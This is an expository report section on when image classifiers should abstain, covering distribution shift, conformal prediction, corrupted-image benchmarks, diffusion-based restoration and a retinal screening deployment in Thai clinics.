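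Even a perfect ranking doesn't help much if the threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose a tumour classifier's images fall into three groups, with scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70. The groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the images at the old hospital, and 30%, 40% and 30% at the new one. Both hospitals use a threshold of 0.85.

| | Old hospital | New hospital, accurate scores | New hospital, inflated scores |
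|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Selective risk | 3.0% | 6.1% | 14.7% |

In the middle column, every score is still the true probability of a correct answer. Coverage falls and the error rate doubles only because the new hospital has fewer easy images. Someone who follows Chow's rule has no reason to change the threshold, since the decision to answer or abstain on each image is still right. But a hospital that promised 90% coverage or a 3% error rate now breaks its promise. Restoring the 3% error rate would reduce coverage to about 39%, and restoring 90% coverage would raise the error rate to 11.4%.

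The last column adds the overconfidence that Rabanser and Papernot describe. The classifier is now right on only 75% of the images it scores at 0.90, which raises the error rate but doesn't change the coverage. The hospital can spot a fall in coverage by counting abstentions, but it has to check some of the answers to find out that the scores are inflated.

Liang and colleagues choose their threshold on a small set of labelled calibration images and leave open how to collect that set. Under new conditions, how the images are collected may matter more than the choice between two good scores.

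### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction is a popular way to attach a guarantee to a classifier. It returns a set of labels, rather than just one, that should contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Its usual form, split conformal prediction, works as follows.

1. Take $n$ labelled images that the classifier didn't train on.
2. Give each image a score for how badly its true label fits. A common choice is to add up the class probabilities from the highest down to the true label. If a dog gets 0.60 for "fox" and 0.25 for "dog", its score is 0.85.
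3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate. With 99 images and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new image, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.93, an image with 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.06 for "fox" gets the set {cat, dog}, because the running totals are 0.70, 0.90 and 0.96, and only the first two are below the threshold. A system can answer when the set is small and abstain when it is large.

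The guarantee needs no assumption about the network, but it requires the new images to be exchangeable with the calibration images. This means that the order of the images carries no information, so a new image is as likely as any other to have an unusually high score. Slides from a new hospital break this condition. The guarantee also holds only on average over all images. Papers call the share of sets that contain the right label "coverage", but this report uses the term "inclusion rate" to distinguish it from the share of images that get an answer.

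### An average of 86% and a worst class of zero

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested this guarantee on the vision-language models CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They set the thresholds for a 90% inclusion rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then switched to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings of each class. The overall inclusion rate was still 86% for all three models, but for the worst class it was zero, so the right label was missing from the set for every drawing of that class.

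The lowest inclusion rate among 1,000 classes can be misleading, since one odd class is enough to produce it. The share of classes with rates below 70%, which was 10–12%, is more informative. With 50 drawings per class, a method that truly included the right label 90% of the time in every class would almost never have even one class below 70%.

The average inclusion rate hides these classes because it depends mostly on images that the model classifies correctly. The sets for those images contained the right label 97–99% of the time, compared with 65–75% for misclassified images, so a class's rate tends to be low when the model misclassifies most of its sketches. Across classes, the inclusion rate on the sketches had a correlation of about 0.7 with accuracy on them. Its correlation with accuracy, confidence and inclusion rate on the old photographs was only 0.06 to 0.19, so results on familiar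 images did little to predict which classes would fail.

Sharma and Dutta then tried several repairs. The table shows their results for CLIP.

| Method | Data from the new conditions | Overall inclusion rate | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | none | 0.862 | 0.00 | 26.7 |
| One threshold per class, from photographs | none | 0.873 | 0.00 | 45.3 |
| One threshold per group of similar classes | none | 0.830 | 0.00 | 29.6 |
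| Conf-OT | unlabelled images | 0.898 | 0.00 | 27.9 |
| One threshold per class, from sketches | labels for every class | 0.911 | 0.75 | 39.2 |

Conf-OT adjusts the scores of a whole batch of new images so that the predicted classes occur in the same proportions as in the calibration set. It restored average coverage but didn't help the worst class. Raising the target for average coverage to 99.9% didn't help much either. The worst class reached only 31% coverage, and prediction sets contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 labels.

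Only labelled sketches helped the worst class, and they have to cover every class. With five labelled sketches for a class and $\alpha=0.1$, step 3 uses the sixth smallest of five scores, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every label. With 15 labelled sketches per class, or 15,000 in total, the worst class reached only about 53%.

When the system abstained on images with more than five labels in their set, the inclusion rate on the rest was 88–90%, but it abstained on 26% of the sketches with SigLIP and 53% with CLIP. This doesn't make the hard classes safer, because the system mostly abstains on them, as it did on rare classes in ImageNet-LT. Set size was also only about as good as the simpler top softmax probability at choosing which images to answer.

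Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. The most accurate one in the audit classified 73% of the sketches correctly, yet 11% of its classes fell below the 70% line. The problem also occurs without new conditions. On photographs of 196 kinds of car, with thresholds set on the same kind of photographs, CLIP's inclusion rate was 90% overall but 18% for its worst class. Medical models may have the same weakness, since *LATA* (Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) also describes large sets and uneven rates across classes, especially when training examples are few and unbalanced.

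### A guarantee under any shift

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when conditions change. PQ-learning, which Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), still provides a guarantee by letting the system abstain as often as necessary. P is the source of the old images and Q is the source of the new ones. The guarantee holds no matter how P and Q differ, even if an adversary picks the new images.

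The learner receives labelled old images and unlabelled new ones. It then produces a classifier and an abstention rule that, with high probability, satisfy two conditions for a small number $\varepsilon$:

- the system gives a wrong answer on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the new images;
- it abstains on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the old images.

The second condition rules out the trivial solution of never answering.

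The method trains a classifier, then looks for others that fit the old labels about as well but disagree with it on many new images. It abstains on images where they disagree. If every fox in the old images had a red coat and a bushy tail, a rule based on colour and one based on tails would fit equally well. They would disagree about a grey fox, and there would be no way to tell from the old labels which rule is right.

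The guarantee requires that one fixed rule labels both the old and new images and belongs to a known family of limited complexity. More complex families need more images. The learner also needs a procedure that finds the best-fitting rules in the family, and no known procedure is certain to do this for large neural networks.

The main cost is in rejections. The share of new images that the system rejects is at most

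$$\varepsilon + d(P,Q),$$

where $d(P,Q)$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of images. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the distance is 0.3, the system may reject up to 32% of the new images. If the new hospital's stain makes its slides perfectly recognizable, the distance is 1 and the bound allows the system to reject everything, even if the tumours look the same as before. The actual rejection rate can be much lower when all the well-fitting classifiers agree. But a family as flexible as large neural networks will usually contain some that fit the old labels and disagree about the new slides.

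*Towards Optimally Abstaining from Prediction with OOD Test Examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) bounds the effect of the shift in Chow's terms, where each abstention incurs a loss of $c$. The shift raises the expected loss by at most $c$ times the distance. With $c=0.1$ and a distance of 1, that bound is 0.1, which equals the loss from abstaining on every image. For a hospital in this position, the theory limits the added loss but doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label any images.

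### Recalibrating on local labels

The most direct remedy is to label some images from the new hospital and reset the threshold. The hospital can choose a threshold and then check 59 randomly selected images that score above it. If the classifier is right on all 59, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, because a classifier with a 5% error rate would get all 59 right less than 5% of the time ($0.95^{59}\approx0.048$). If the hospital finds three errors, it needs about 153 images to reach the same conclusion.

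Checking each class separately takes more labels, since 59 accepted images may include very few tumours. But Camelyon17 has only two classes, so labelling enough images of each is far easier than labelling 15 sketches of each of 1,000 classes. A hospital in this position should probably recalibrate before trying anything more complicated.

When no local labels are available, thresholds may be set on images from harder conditions instead. Sharma and Dutta set thresholds on sketches and got an inclusion rate of about 93% on ordinary photographs, above the 90% target. Thresholds set on an easier collection of photographs gave only 88–89% on sketches. The user has to know in advance which conditions are harder, and this method corrects only the average inclusion rate.

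Recalibration can't fix confidence scores that fail to rank correct answers above mistakes. If the classifier's confident mistakes at the new hospital get the same scores as its correct answers, the only safe threshold may be one that rejects nearly everything.

### Adapting the model

Adapting the classifier to the new images can improve both its answers and how it ranks them by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot recommend several methods without testing them. The simplest is fine-tuning on local labelled images. Another recalculates the averages that many networks use to put their features on a common scale. It needs only unlabelled slides and could correct for a stain that makes everything darker. A third, called Tent, adjusts the network during use to make its predictions more certain.

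Each of these changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer applies. Tent is especially risky for a system that abstains, because it raises confidence whether or not the answers are right. The hospital should therefore adapt the model before recalibrating.

It should also use different labelled images for the two steps. In *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025) show that adapting a model on its calibration images breaks exchangeability and makes the inclusion rate miss its target. The adapted model fits those images better than it will fit new ones. They therefore designed Conf-OT to adapt without labels.

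Koh and colleagues found that existing methods for training models to handle new conditions didn't close the performance gap on their datasets. A hospital shouldn't assume that a model with a reputation for robustness will work on its own slides.

### Training the selector on simulated shifts

A developer who can't get any images from the new hospital can still prepare for a change. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) leave the classifier as it is and train a second network, the selector, to decide when to abstain. They alter the old images in many ways to imitate new conditions, and train the selector to do well even on the alterations that cause the most trouble.

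Unlike the usual selector, this one is meant to accept images whose predicted probabilities are reliable, even when they are low. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% risk of lung cancer. In one group, about 30% develop cancer whichever scanner took the images. In the other, the rate is 10% with one scanner and 60% with another. The selector should accept the first group and reject the second. A doctor can use a reliable 30% estimate, but a system that needs few wrong labels may do better to abstain on both groups.

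Fisch and colleagues report good results on several image classification tasks and on lung cancer risk. The method's success depends on whether the simulated changes resemble the real ones. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that networks can withstand artificial corruptions and still fail on images from a different collection. One method that improved robustness on a standard dataset consistently reduced it on satellite imagery. Simulated shifts are therefore most promising when the developer knows roughly what will change, such as the colour of a stain. Even then, the new hospital should check a sample of accepted slides before relying on the selector.

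## Heavily corrupted images

Static from a failing sensor can hide the animal in a photo, whereas slides from a new hospital look different but still show the tissue clearly. A fox is still recognizable through light static, but if the static is heavy enough, nobody could tell the fox from a dog, and the system can only abstain or ask for another picture.

### How ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are built

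*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual test sets for this problem, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Both consist of ordinary test images damaged by software, using the same 15 kinds of corruption in four families.

- Noise changes individual pixels at random. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. (This is damage to the picture, unlike the label noise that arises when annotators disagree.)
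- Blur comes from bad focus, frosted glass, a moving camera or zooming.
- Weather covers snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital damage covers changes in contrast, local stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every original photograph yields 75 damaged ones. Some of the damage is random, so no two images have the same fog, for example. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "noise" image also contains a little compression damage.

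A damaged image keeps the label of its original, even if the damage has removed everything a person would need to recognize the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich say the severities range "from negligible to pulverizing", but the images in the sets that people can no longer identify are not marked.

### Accuracy and confidence as the damage gets worse

Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a classifier's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

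$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages this ratio over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7%. ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), so its lower mCE does not necessarily mean that corruption affects it less. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared only the increase in error caused by corruption, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

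Multiplying each ratio by AlexNet's error rate gives ResNet-50's own error rates, averaged here over the five severities.

| Family | Average error | Easiest type | Hardest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 74% | Gaussian noise, 71% | impulse noise, 77% |
| Blur | 65% | motion blur, 61% | frosted glass, 74% |
| Weather | 54% | brightness, 32% | snow, 68% |
| Digital | 54% | JPEG compression, 47% | contrast, 61% |

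Across all corruptions and severities, ResNet-50 classifies about 39% of images correctly, down from 76% on clean images. *SteeringTTA* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 averages 18.4% accuracy at severity 5, ranging from 3.0% to 54.8% depending on the corruption. Its results come from a small sample of five splits with 100 photographs each.

Abstention also gets worse as corruption becomes more severe. On CIFAR-10-C, Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap to a perfect ordering widened, as it did on the slides from a new hospital. The classifiers were again overconfident, and a classifier can become more overconfident even as its confidence falls. Suppose its average confidence falls from 95% on clean images to 70% on corrupted ones, while its accuracy falls from 93% to 45%. Its confidence then exceeds its accuracy by 25 percentage points, up from 2.

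### Is noise harder than other damage?

In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) reports that abstention worked worse under noise than for outliers, rare classes or unfamiliar inputs in tests of KLoSNet, a confidence score for evidential networks. These networks output a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, described by one number per class. With three classes, (101, 1, 1) means strong evidence for the first class, (51, 51, 1) means the same total evidence split between the first two, and (1, 1, 1) means almost no evidence.

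A score called KLoS measures how far these numbers are from the ideal pattern for the predicted class, here (101, 1, 1), so it can detect both conflicting and missing evidence. However, KLoS can miss a confident error, because the numbers can lie close to the ideal pattern for the wrong class. A small additional network called KLoSNet therefore estimates the distance from the ideal pattern for the true class.

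Corbière mixed clean CIFAR images with damaged ones and compared several scores by AURC. Noise was the hardest type of damage for all of them. The best scores differed only slightly. Under weather damage on CIFAR-10-C, for example, KLoSNet had an AURC of 0.427 and ConfidNet, which learns to predict the probability of the true class, had 0.434.

However, Corbière counted every damaged image as an error, so a system would be penalized for answering even if it correctly labelled a slightly blurred cat. The test therefore measures how well a score separates damaged images from clean ones that the classifier gets right. Extra misclassifications can't explain the higher AURC for noise. The higher AURC suggests that noisy images got scores closer to those of correctly labelled clean images.

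Even that is uncertain, because Corbière warns that the noise results varied widely between training runs. The thesis's detailed tables also seem to have misplaced column labels, since they give KLoSNet an AURC of 47% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.9% on JPEG-compressed ones. The averages for each family may also be wrong if they used the same labels.

More recent results don't settle the question. Rabanser and Papernot's curves for CIFAR-10-C don't separate noise from other corruptions, and *SteeringTTA* measures accuracy without abstention. The error rates for ResNet-50 support part of the claim, although frosted-glass blur causes about as many errors as noise. More errors raise AURC even if the score ranks images equally well, so a system that has to keep its error rate low will probably have to abstain more often under noise. It is still unclear whether confidence scores are also worse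 at ranking noisy images.

### When the content is gone

A simple calculation shows how noise destroys the information in a picture. Suppose a sensor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, and a system has to decide which of two known, equally likely pictures it is looking at. Let $d$ be the distance between the two clean pictures, meaning the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences. The best possible accuracy is then

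$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the table below, the cat and hedgehog pictures are 8 apart and the fox and dog pictures are 2 apart.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Cat or hedgehog | Fox or dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 8 | 69.1% | 55.0% |

At $\sigma=2$, a system could still tell the cat from the hedgehog, but the noise hides most of the difference between the fox and the dog. The amount of noise that makes a picture impossible to classify therefore depends on the classes. Real animals appear in many places and poses, so classifying them is harder than choosing between two known pictures.

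Denoising can't get around this limit, because a denoiser uses only the noisy picture and general information about what pictures look like, and the best possible classifier for noisy pictures would already use both. Denoising can help real classifiers because they fall well short of that ideal, especially if they were trained only on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a comparison in which people recognized pictures with Gaussian noise and blur better than networks did, even after the networks had trained on the same distortions, so the pictures must still have contained much of the information the networks missed.

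### Drift towards one constant prediction

Once nothing is left of the picture, the best prediction is how common each class is. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks often move towards this prediction without any training on damaged images. As inputs become less like the training data, the outputs tend towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without looking at the input, which they call the optimal constant solution. For an ordinary classifier, this solution is each class's share of the training set.

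Their explanation starts with a single layer, which computes $W\phi + b$, where $\phi$ is the vector of features from the previous layer, $W$ is the matrix of learned weights and $b$ is the vector of biases. The biases don't depend on the image.

1. Training makes $W$ respond strongly to a few directions in feature space, the ones that training images use.
2. The features of an unfamiliar image point partly in other directions, so $W\phi$ is smaller.
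3. The same thing happens in later layers, and the signal from the image shrinks further.
4. The biases then largely determine the output. In the trained networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced something close to the optimal constant solution.

Suppose 60% of the garden camera's training pictures show cats, 20% dogs, 10% foxes, 8% hedgehogs and 2% badgers. The classifier's biases alone would predict each animal with these same percentages. A picture of a fox adds a signal to the "fox" logit, and the table shows what happens as damage weakens that signal.

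| Signal for "fox" | Probability of fox | Probability of cat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.01 | fox |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | fox |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.51 | cat |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | cat |

The top probability first falls to 0.45 and then rises to 0.60 as the answer changes to "cat". A threshold of 0.9 would reject all but the first row. But if cats made up 95% of the training set, the same threshold would accept pure static as a cat.

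Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10-C, drawings of ImageNet classes and one text dataset. They measured the shift by training a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The easier it was to tell them apart, the closer the network's predictions generally were to the constant. Inside networks for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, noise and rotation shrank the signal in later layers, as the explanation requires. The same happened in an ImageNet network given drawings.

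They also prove a version of the argument for simplified networks. In very deep and wide ones, each layer comes to depend almost entirely on one direction, so a feature vector with little component in that direction shrinks to nearly zero. The result for the constant is weaker, because the final bias matches the balance of classes only if the training images closest to the decision boundary have the same balance as the whole training set.

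The drift is only a tendency, and it can stop early. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random static an average top probability of 91%, while a complete drift would have brought it down to about 10%. Kang and colleagues also found two cases where outputs moved away from the constant. In one, they had deliberately altered digits to fool the network. In the other, a network estimated people's ages from photographs. Blur made its estimates drift as expected, but impulse noise strengthened the signal and raised them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

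An animal classifier might similarly mistake speckles for a hedgehog's spines. This could help explain why noise caused problems for Corbière's scores, but nobody has tested whether it does.

### Making the constant prediction "abstain"

Kang and colleagues use the drift for abstention by training a network to predict rewards instead of class probabilities. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right, as under Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$. The network predicts the reward for each class and for abstaining, and the system chooses the option with the highest predicted reward.

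With ten equally common classes, choosing the same class for every image would earn $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ on average, while abstaining would earn 0. If the predicted rewards drift to these averages, the system abstains without a separate threshold. This works only if no class is too common. If 85% of the training pictures from a garden showed cats, the average reward for "cat" would be 0.25, and the system would label static as "cat" instead of abstaining.

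On CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, the reward network abstained more often as the shift grew. On shifted images, it earned much more reward than a standard classifier, and this gain was large compared with how far it still fell short of an oracle. But the standard classifier couldn't abstain, and the oracle was a softmax threshold calibrated on the shifted images themselves. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary softmax score with a threshold of 0.8, which is the obvious competitor. So the experiment shows that a system can use the drift, but not that predicting rewards beats Chow's rule. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably not the best available.

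### Denoising with a diffusion model

Under moderate noise, a system that abstains rejects images it could still classify. In an early attempt at denoising, Hendrycks and Dietterich used non-local means, which replaces each pixel with an average of pixels whose surroundings look similar. They set its strength from an estimate of the noise in each image, but the mCE of ResNet-50 got worse, rising from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suggest that this was probably because the method removed fine detail even from images without noise, which outweighed the gains on noisy ones.

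Newer methods use a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA) for classifying damaged images. The classifier and the diffusion model both train on the original, undamaged data and then stay fixed.

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the damaged image $x_0$. In the usual notation,
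$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon,$$
where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The new noise drowns out the damage, together with some of the picture's fine detail.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step. Its output tends to look like a training image. Guidance from the damaged image keeps the result close to the original scene at the same time.
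3. Classify both the damaged image and the restored one.
4. Combine the two predictions, so that a bad restoration does less harm.

Adding too little noise in the first step leaves the damage in place, while adding too much erases the animal, and the diffusion model may then replace it with a different one.

Combining the predictions for the original and restored images helps to preserve accuracy on clean images, but it can still reduce coverage. Suppose the classifier gives a clean image of a fox 0.97 for "fox", but restoration alters the muzzle, and the restored image gets 0.40 for "fox" and 0.60 for "dog". A plain average gives 0.685 for "fox", so the top label is still correct. But with a threshold of 0.9, the system now abstains on an image it would have classified correctly without restoration.

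Gao and colleagues report that DDA was more robust on ImageNet-C than methods that adapt the classifier, across various corruptions and networks. DDA also works on one image at a time. Those other methods got worse when batches were small, when consecutive images were related and when corruptions were mixed, all of which could easily happen with a garden camera. In principle, DDA should help most with noise and other fine-grained damage. Fog and low contrast change the whole scene, so DDA's guidance, which preserves the scene, may preserve them too.

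### What restoration costs

A classifier needs one pass through its network, while a diffusion model needs a pass for every denoising step. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests similar methods as a defence against deliberate attacks. In its official settings, one of them, Divide-and-Conquer, uses 200 steps and an ensemble of 20 restorations, or 4,000 passes per image if every restoration runs all the steps. The paper also tests a version with four passes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Decorruptor-CM, which saves time by training a model to do the same work in fewer steps.

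Larger images require more computation. Diffusion-based defences commonly shrink the input to 256 by 256 pixels or cut it into tiles. Shrinking can lose a small hedgehog at the edge of the lawn. Tiling keeps it, but a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels needs at least 16 tiles of 256 by 256 pixels.

Restoration can also damage images that were fine. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that diffusion models tend to produce images similar to their training data, so they can make a classifier mislabel a new image it would otherwise have got right. In its tests on ImageNet, diffusion-based methods also reproduced the pictures less faithfully than a method without diffusion. This work also concerns deliberate attacks, but the same weakness could cause restoration to add fur to a hairless cat. It could also distort a noisy image of a badger if the diffusion model was trained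 on thousands of cats and only a dozen badgers.

### How restoration can invent evidence

Restoring a noisy image can make a wrong answer look more certain, which is the worst outcome for abstention. Suppose noise has left a picture that is equally likely to show a fox or a dog. A good diffusion model will produce a sharp fox half the time and a sharp dog the other half, rather than a blurry mixture of the two. If the classifier gives each restored image a score of 0.98, the system reports 98% confidence but is right only half the time.

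Averaging this with the original prediction helps only if the original confidence was suitably low. Suppose the system abstains below a threshold of 0.9. If the classifier gave the noisy picture 0.5 for "fox", the average is 0.74 and the system abstains. If the classifier was overconfident and gave 0.9, the average is 0.94 and the system answers.

A better check is to restore the same picture several times with different random noise. If $y$ is the noisy picture and $x$ a possible clean version of it, then

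$$p(k\mid y) = \int p(k\mid x)\,p(x\mid y)\,dx,$$

so the probability of class $k$ is an average over all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noise. With a perfect diffusion model and a perfect classifier, averaging over many restorations would give the right answer, here 0.5 for each animal. Disagreement between restorations is then a sign that the content is gone. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that has rarely seen badgers could turn one into a cat every time.

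Some newer methods make the classifier's confidence harder to interpret. *SteeringTTA* guides the diffusion process with a reward based partly on the classifier's top probabilities. This may well improve accuracy, but it also favours restorations that the classifier classifies with high confidence, so that confidence is no longer independent evidence that the answer is right.

### Training on damaged images

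When a classifier is trained on damaged images, most of the extra computation happens during training, and it still needs only one pass per picture. But what it learns about one kind of damage often doesn't carry over to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work in which training on one type of blur was not enough for other blurs, and training on several blurs slightly reduced performance. They also tried stability training, which teaches a network to give a noisy image the same probabilities as its clean original. It raised the mean corruption error (mCE) at every setting they tested and didn't help even with unfamiliar types of noise.

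Broader changes worked better. The table shows the mCE after each change to the standard ResNet-50 set-up.

| Change | mCE |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Non-local means denoising | 82.1% |
| Evening out local contrast, with some retraining | 74.5% |
| Adding stylized training images | 69.3% |
| Switching to ResNeXt-50 | 68.2% |
| Switching to ResNeXt-101, a larger network | 62.2% |

The stylized images are photographs repainted in other styles, which makes texture a less reliable cue. That should also help prevent mistakes like the one the age network made with noise. These figures, all from 2019, measure errors without abstention, so they don't show whether the confidence scores improved too.

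Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on the 15 test corruptions, because the test would then overestimate how well the classifier handles new kinds of corruption. They supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. But someone whose camera has a known fault should probably train on exactly that fault.

Such training could also teach a network when to make less confident predictions. If static completely hides the content of some training images, the network minimizes its average loss on them by predicting how common each class is. It would then learn this constant prediction directly instead of drifting towards it. But if it memorizes the images' labels, it may learn to make confident predictions on static.

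### A procedure for damaged pictures

A system could combine these methods as follows.

1. Estimate how badly the picture is damaged. To set the limits, damage labelled photographs to known degrees and record where the classifier starts to fail and where people do.
2. If the damage is light, classify the picture as usual. If people could no longer recognize the animal, abstain and request a new picture where possible.
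3. In between, restore the picture several times and classify each version.
4. Answer if the restorations agree and their average score is above the threshold. Otherwise abstain.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure together, but none of the experiments below covers all of it.

| Work | Estimates damage | Restores | Combines predictions | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | yes | yes | no | no |
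| Gao and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no |
| Kang and colleagues | no | no | no | yes |
| Corbière | no | no | no | yes |
| Rabanser and Papernot | no | no | no | yes |

Only one experiment used an estimate of the damage to control restoration. It restored images with non-local means, which raised the error. A diffusion model may do better, but a bad estimate could still trigger restoration of undamaged images.

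A rule of answering only when the restored image and the corrupted image get the same label would be too strict under heavy corruption. The ResNet-50 in *SteeringTTA* classified only 18.4% of images correctly at severity 5 without restoration. A system that required agreement with those answers could be right on at most 18.4% of the images, however good the denoiser was. Comparing several restorations with one another avoids this limit.

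The threshold in the last step should come from labelled damaged pictures that have gone through the same restoration, because restoration changes a picture's score. Those pictures should include some that people can't identify. Otherwise, the threshold may look safe only because every test picture still had recoverable content.

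## Unreadable retinal photographs in screening clinics

When a picture is too poor to classify, the best response is often to take another one. In diabetic eye screening, a nurse can photograph the patient's eye again within a minute, so this setting shows what retakes can achieve and what happens to patients when a retake fails.

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early. Clinic staff photograph the retina through the pupil, and a specialist or a classifier looks for signs of damage, such as leaking vessels.

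Some retinal classifiers first check each photograph's quality and reject those that are too poor to read, which doctors call ungradable. This check is an abstention rule, but it scores the picture's quality rather than the classifier's confidence in its answer. It can therefore reject pictures that the classifier would have got right, as a novelty detector can with pictures taken in snow.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

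Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry wants to screen 60% of these patients every year. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before Google's classifier arrived. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks and typically got results one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually had an answer within days. The classifier could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

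The researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months, watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the system. A separate study measured the classifier's accuracy at the same time.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a quality threshold, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) mentions blur and dark areas, which can hide parts of the retina that the classifier needs.

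The camera and the size of the pupil also affect image quality. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven models in Thailand's national screening programme, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels, all designed for use without the eye drops that dilate the pupil to let in more light. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review of studies from several countries, includes small pupils and undilated photographs among the causes of ungradable images.

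Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the rejected picture showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing pictures, although editing, like denoising, can't recover detail the camera never recorded. Even a retake was slow, because each image had to be uploaded to remote computers, which took 60 to 90 seconds according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

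Referring every rejected patient would also use up specialist time the classifier was meant to save. If the system rejected a fifth of the 2.7 million patients in the ministry's annual target, each specialist would get about 2,700 extra referrals a year.

During the study, Beede and her colleagues changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. Some patients could then avoid the trip, because a specialist can sometimes read an image that the software rejects.

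These observations are good evidence of the burdens a refusal creates, but they can't show whether the system refused the right images. The nurses believed many rejected eyes were healthy, but their ability to read the photographs varied, so their belief isn't conclusive. A proper test needs an expert diagnosis for every refused image and the answer the classifier would have given. If the classifier would have been right on refused images as often as on accepted ones, the rule prevented no more errors than refusing the same number of images at random. The study may also have missed some of the patients whom refusals would burden most. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they worried about the time and cost of referrals.

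The accuracy study *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) were referred. This figure combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many patients were referred because of ungradable images. Although retinal specialists checked every image, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a published comment on the study, describes the idea that software judges ungradable images more objectively than busy staff as "implied but unproven".

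### Retakes and eye drops in the IDx-DR trial

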